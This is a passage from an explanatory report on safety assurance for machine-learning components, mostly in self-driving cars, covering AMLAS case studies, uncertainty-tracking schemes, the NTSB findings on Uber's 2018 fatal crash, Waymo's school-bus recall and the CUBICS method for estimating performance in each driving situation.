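Borg and colleagues report several difficulties with measurement. A detector's box that overlaps a pedestrian too little counts as a false positive even though somebody is there, which confused newcomers so much that the team recommends internal training. The team also had to choose which pixels to send to the autoencoder. The whole image showed nightfall or fog but obscured small objects, so they sent only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than ten metres away. Because a simulator contains only what somebody has scripted, they had very few kinds of object other than pedestrians.

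Companies were also so reluctant to suggest any liability that the project largely removed the record of what each partner had contributed. An assessor of a real car would need that record to judge whether the testers were independent.

### Later uses, and models that learn by trial and error

AMLAS has spread beyond cars. Paterson and colleagues describe applying the full method to a wildfire alert system, where the hazards were missed fires and false alarms. Another group applied it to a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. The hard part was the beginning, when clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists further safety cases for ML in vehicles, including one for software that predicts the movements of other road users and one for a small research car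 made by Quanser. The team working on the Quanser car used only three AMLAS stages, and only after the component had been built.

The sepsis system and the Quanser car use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. AMLAS deals mainly with supervised learning, and its data stage fits reinforcement learning badly because there is no fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) replaces the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal tests and verification, and the developers don't see the verification plan. The other stages change less, though the error log has to record sequences of actions because a single action is often neither safe nor unsafe.

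Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. It had to succeed at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials it met all three requirements, with a success rate of 60.2%. The verification team ran 500 trials with random starting positions and measured a success rate of 60.8%. When the team ran 250 more trials that started close to the obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose from about 16 steps to 23. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle shouldn't advance to the next stage and advise returning to the data stage.

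This shows why the verification plan should include situations chosen to be difficult. With 500 trials, a 95% confidence interval around 60.8% runs from about 57% to 65%, and with 250 trials the interval around 57.6% runs from about 51% to 64%. Both intervals contain the 60% limit, so neither the pass nor the failure on success rate is certain. A second verification team with the same plan could have reached the opposite verdict by chance. The time limit applies to each mission, but the test result is an average, and an average of 16 steps can include many missions above 20. The process specifies who tests and when, but the team chooses the number of trials. So far, only the designers of the process have tried it, on a problem they invented for the purpose.

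### Templates for newer AI systems

Some AI systems don't fit this sequence because their owners didn't train them and can't list in advance what they can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for such systems. The researchers, most of them at Australia's national science agency, classify the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case may contain. For example, a claim may be about what a system can't do, and an argument may compare the system with an existing one.

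They also supply patterns for awkward situations. One is for systems with no agreed right answer, such as the government tool for evaluating tenders in their case study. The developer can then argue only that the new system is no worse than the current process, which is reasonable if somebody has measured the current process. Lee and colleagues point out that the systems used for comparison have often never been certified. Another pattern is for models that change after the assessment, which can happen without notice when an outside company maintains the model.

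The classification should reduce disagreement about what terms mean. Lee and colleagues observe that two organisations may both make a "robustness claim" and mean different things by it. But the categories overlap by design, so two teams could still file the same argument under different types. There is also a pattern for deciding whether to accept a risk by comparing it with a threshold, which a team can use to state its stopping rule. The team still has to justify the threshold, as the carmaker does for its detector.

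### Processes aimed at uncertainty itself

In AMLAS, a doubt about wheelchair users might appear in the data requirements, the test results and the error log without anyone tracking it across all three. Other researchers have proposed managing each uncertainty from the time it is discovered until it is closed.

One proposal comes from work on self-adaptive systems, which monitor their own performance and change their configuration to keep meeting their goals. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers in two rounds, with 54 and 51 participants. Participants disagreed about what uncertainty is, and the survey found a need for standard ways to handle it. Over 70% of the second group believed that engineers can build such systems to cope with changes nobody anticipated. The paper uses the answers to outline an "initial reference process",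 a set of coordinated activities for the whole life cycle.

If experts disagree about what counts as an uncertainty, two teams may start with different lists, so a shared process has some value even at this level. But the evidence behind it is a survey of researchers' opinions, which can't determine when to stop testing a particular product, such as how many night drives the carmaker should record. Hezavehi and colleagues present the process as a starting point for further research, not as something teams have tried.

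In *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, Zhang, Yue and He (2026) present a more recent scheme that tracks each uncertainty separately while the system is running. They designed it for groups of large language models (LLMs) that work together, in this case to interpret ultrasound scans of the heart. Each uncertainty passes through states such as "Detected", "Characterized", "Mitigated" and "Resolved". The scheme draws on an existing standard for describing uncertainty, which connects each uncertainty to a particular belief, its cause, the evidence and the risk.

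In these examples, the right remedy depends on the cause of the uncertainty. A general triage program may classify a heart rate of 140 as an emergency, while a children's program classifies it as normal for a newborn. More data wouldn't help, because the same number means different things in the two programs. If a hospital buys an ultrasound machine that gives higher readings, the system may start reporting healthy patients as abnormal, and the remedy is to recalibrate it.

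A carmaker could keep the same kind of record. Engineers might find that the detector often misses wheelchair users at night, trace this to a lack of training images, and lower the car's speed after dark while they collect more. The team can use "Resolved" as a stopping rule only if it has decided what evidence an entry needs to be marked that way. For example, if the limit were one miss in 100 encounters, it could require 299 independent night encounters with wheelchair users without a miss. Without such a condition, one team might close the entry after retraining the detector and another only after a new test.

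Zhang and colleagues report that the scheme made diagnostic reasoning more reliable in a real heart-ultrasound system built with clinicians. This trial was more realistic than a survey or a study of an invented vehicle, but the scheme's designers ran it themselves. They also describe the full framework as a long-term vision.

### Paperwork without safety

A team can complete every step of any of these methods and still build a dangerous product. The Nimrod aircraft was unsafe despite having a safety case. Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can have dangerous results.

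SMIRK gives this worry some support. The published argument at the end of each AMLAS stage is little more than a list of the documents that fill the pattern. The list for verification includes the requirements, the data and the model, but no reason why three human figures are enough. The main accuracy number came from an example in the guidance. The 1% limit in the requirement had become 3% by the time of the test, and the safety case was still formally complete.

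Yet the same project also produced unwanted results. The detector exceeded the team's written limit on false positives in both the internal tests and the verification. In the reinforcement learning example, trials that the developers couldn't prepare for turned an earlier pass into a fail. Outsiders can find the 3% limit and the missed construction worker only because Borg and colleagues published the requirements next to detailed results. A company that wrote less down would have had the same problems, but people would have been less likely to notice them.

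Nobody in these studies gave the same component to two teams, or compared a team using AMLAS with one working in its usual way, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Any company that fixed its limits early, kept testers and developers apart, and let outsiders read the results would probably get some of the benefit without the patterns. The patterns do help an assessor see what is missing, provided they require the right information. If the verification pattern had required the number of independent people in the test data and the source of each limit, the SMIRK team would have had to report that there were three people and that the limits came from an example in the guidance, and a reviewer could have objected to both.

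## What systems in operation show

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined the data the car had recorded. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timed list of how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

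| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
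| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software tracked the woman from a distance of about 107 metres until the crash. But whenever her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It had no movement to extrapolate from, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software combined her recent positions with a goal typical of that kind of object. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so when it classified her as either, it predicted that she would travel alongside the car, although she was walking across the road.

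The changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty. Software that labels the same object a vehicle, then unknown, then a bicycle within three seconds can't identify it, and a cautious design could slow the car for that reason alone. Instead, each time the classification changed, Uber's software discarded the evidence that the pedestrian was moving.

The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the supervisor. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause sudden, extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. By then braking within the limit could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an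 alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit her at 39 mph.

### Perception, design and management

According to the NTSB, the perception error was that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The investigators wrote that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system, so developers should anticipate such failures and add other layers of protection.

Several design decisions left the car with little protection. The software discarded tracking history, couldn't assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, and wouldn't brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also set Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The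 car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Perception failures are hard to separate completely from design failures, because the NTSB attributes the failure to classify her partly to a design that didn't account for jaywalkers.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of supervisors and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB blamed on a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut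 the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the supervisors, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents across its test sites. A test car hit something in only two of them, a bent bollard and a parked car. These figures didn't indicate a risk to pedestrians, and the number of trips couldn't show how often people crossed away from a crosswalk at night or how the software responded. The supervisors could have warned of the risk, because they had met jaywalkers on ordinary test drives. Those encounters contradicted the assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks, which a team would log in AMLAS's deployment stage.

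After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to allow for jaywalking. It also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in each car and set up a safety department. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The developers already knew about this case, so the simulation shows that the repair worked but gives little evidence of how the software would handle a different unusual pedestrian.

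### Robotaxis and school buses

In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Some of its cars had stopped or slowed for a school bus and then driven past while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo traced the problem to a software release of 20 August in its filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

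The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, and the car moved off. Waymo doesn't state in the filing whether a trained model makes these predictions, but Salako and Muhammad include such predictions among the tasks of a typical ML-based driving system.

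Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that prioritizes staying still for a school bus over not blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. Like Uber, Waymo relied on a person to back up uncertain software, and the assistant wrongly answered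 no. The car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but changing the software's priorities wouldn't have corrected the assistant's answer.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had fixed the defect. The agency noted that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update could still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two school months, and roughly nine more had passed since the update. If the update had halved the monthly rate of incidents, about 70% of them would still have come after it. To judge its effect, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update, and what caused each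 violation.

### A separate estimate for each situation

Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA. Police issued the 12 citations over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. That rate understates the problem, because on most of those miles there was no stopped school bus.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep such situations separate. They intend it partly for data from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a car and engineers log its outputs without letting them affect the driving. A carmaker could collect results for a new pedestrian detector this way while the old one still controls the brakes.

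Engineers first divide the operational design domain into situations by combining conditions. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. In each situation, they count how often the component succeeded and failed. After $n$ observations, the remaining uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{W}{n+W}$$

where $W$ is the weight given to what the engineers assumed beforehand. Herd and colleagues set $W$ to 2 for a component that either succeeds or fails. With no observations, $u$ is 1. Eight observations reduce it to 2/10, or 0.2, and 100 reduce it to 2/102, or about 0.02.

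The estimated success rate combines the results with the earlier assumption. If $r$ of the $n$ observations were successes and $a$ is the success rate assumed beforehand, the estimate is

$$E = \frac{r}{n+W} + a\,u$$

Suppose a team assumes its detector finds half of pedestrians in rain at night, and gives that assumption the weight of two observations. If the detector then finds seven of eight pedestrians in those conditions, the estimated detection rate is (7 + 0.5 × 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.8. The assumption affects the estimate less as observations accumulate.

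$u$ depends only on the number of observations, so it isn't a margin of error. If a detector finds 100 pedestrians out of 100, $u$ is 0.02, but the zero-failure bound rules out only miss rates above about 3%. So the team must still compare the results with its error limit.

Engineers weight each situation by its estimated share of driving to get an overall estimate, as Patel and Jung do for weather. The car's classification of the situation may also be uncertain. If the car calculates an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

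In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles and stayed less certain for the rarer situations. Herd and colleagues then tested a camera detector, YOLOv12, on the 10,000 validation images in BDD100K, a public collection of labelled driving images, instead of new data from the road. They counted every labelled person as one observation.

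| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled estimate does not show how badly the detector performs in fog. Weighting the separate estimates produced the same overall figure of 0.653, because the weights came from the same images, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. The practical benefit of the separate estimates is therefore that they show how the detector performs in each situation. If a situation has a low success rate and little uncertainty, the team should improve the model. If the rate looks adequate but the uncertainty is high, the team should test more before using the detector there.

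Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a case for more testing or restricted use. The evidence may already support a stronger conclusion. If the 22 people were independent observations, a detector that finds half of all people in such fog would have less than a 1% chance of finding five or fewer of them. But some may have appeared in the same image, which would leave fewer than 22 independent observations.

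Estimates for small groups are also sensitive to wrong weather labels. Suppose the team wrongly files 1% of the people seen on clear days, about 42, under fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector's success rate for these people matches its clear-day rate, including them would raise the foggy estimate from 0.25 to 0.50 and lower its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03. Herd and colleagues found that misfiling mainly moves the separate estimates closer to the pooled one, but here it would also make a poor detector look better and the evidence look stronger. A team that uses this method should check its weather labels most carefully where it has the fewest observations.

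### What a log has to contain

BDD100K came with a label for every person, but engineers have to work out the right answers for data from the road. Salako and Muhammad explain how they could do this for the safety monitor in their study. If the monitor allowed a planned manoeuvre and nothing else interfered, the outcome shows whether it was right. If it intervened, the outcome is less informative, because a car that braked and stayed safe might also have been safe without braking. Engineers then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, including how other road users would have reacted. Their answer depends on the simulation they use, and the study's calculations assume that every such answer is correct.

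Salako and Muhammad's warning about logs that omit the type of failure applies only once a failure has occurred. In their example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets a very strict target and wants at least 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a given bound. If there have been no failures, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the logs record failure types.

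After one failure, the less detailed log gives the more favourable result. The assessor believes that even a good monitor must fail occasionally, but has no evidence about which type of failure to expect. The most pessimistic belief that fits is that good monitors fail only by missing dangers. If the detailed log records a needless intervention, the monitor must be a bad one under that belief, so the assessor's guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no amount of correct operation can restore it. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further correct decisions.

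This permanent loss of confidence is an extreme case. It doesn't happen if the assessor can justify a minimum rate, however small, for each type of failure.

### Rare events, unrecorded errors and updates

Some situations hardly ever occur. In the BDD100K test, there was one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an estimated success rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which correctly reflects that the team knows almost nothing about this case. More driving fills such gaps slowly. If one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 involves a wheelchair user in fog, a fleet needs about three million pedestrian encounters to collect the 299 that could support a limit of one miss in 100. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations that need data, and a situation nobody has thought of doesn't get an estimate.

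Errors that cause no harm may never enter the records. If a detector misses someone who stays on the pavement, the car doesn't brake and nobody has a reason to check the images. A carmaker that uploads only hard-braking events will therefore collect many false detections and few misses. To find the misses, it also needs to label a random sample of ordinary driving. Violations involving school buses are easier to count where the buses have cameras, as the one in the January incident did. In October 2025 NHTSA judged it highly likely that Waymo's cars had already been in similar incidents, based partly on how far they had driven.

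An update can also make old evidence misleading. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but that record could not include a behaviour that first appeared with the August release. CUBICS currently gives old and new observations equal weight, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this may produce overconfident estimates. Suppose an old detector missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and its replacement misses 25 of the first 500. The new miss rate is 5%, but the combined rate is only about 1.2%.

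Restarting the count after each update, as in the zero-failure test, avoids this but requires much more testing if updates are frequent. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying over evidence from before a change, but these methods assume that the change improved the software. That assumption can be hard to justify, as with Waymo's August release, which introduced the school-bus fault.
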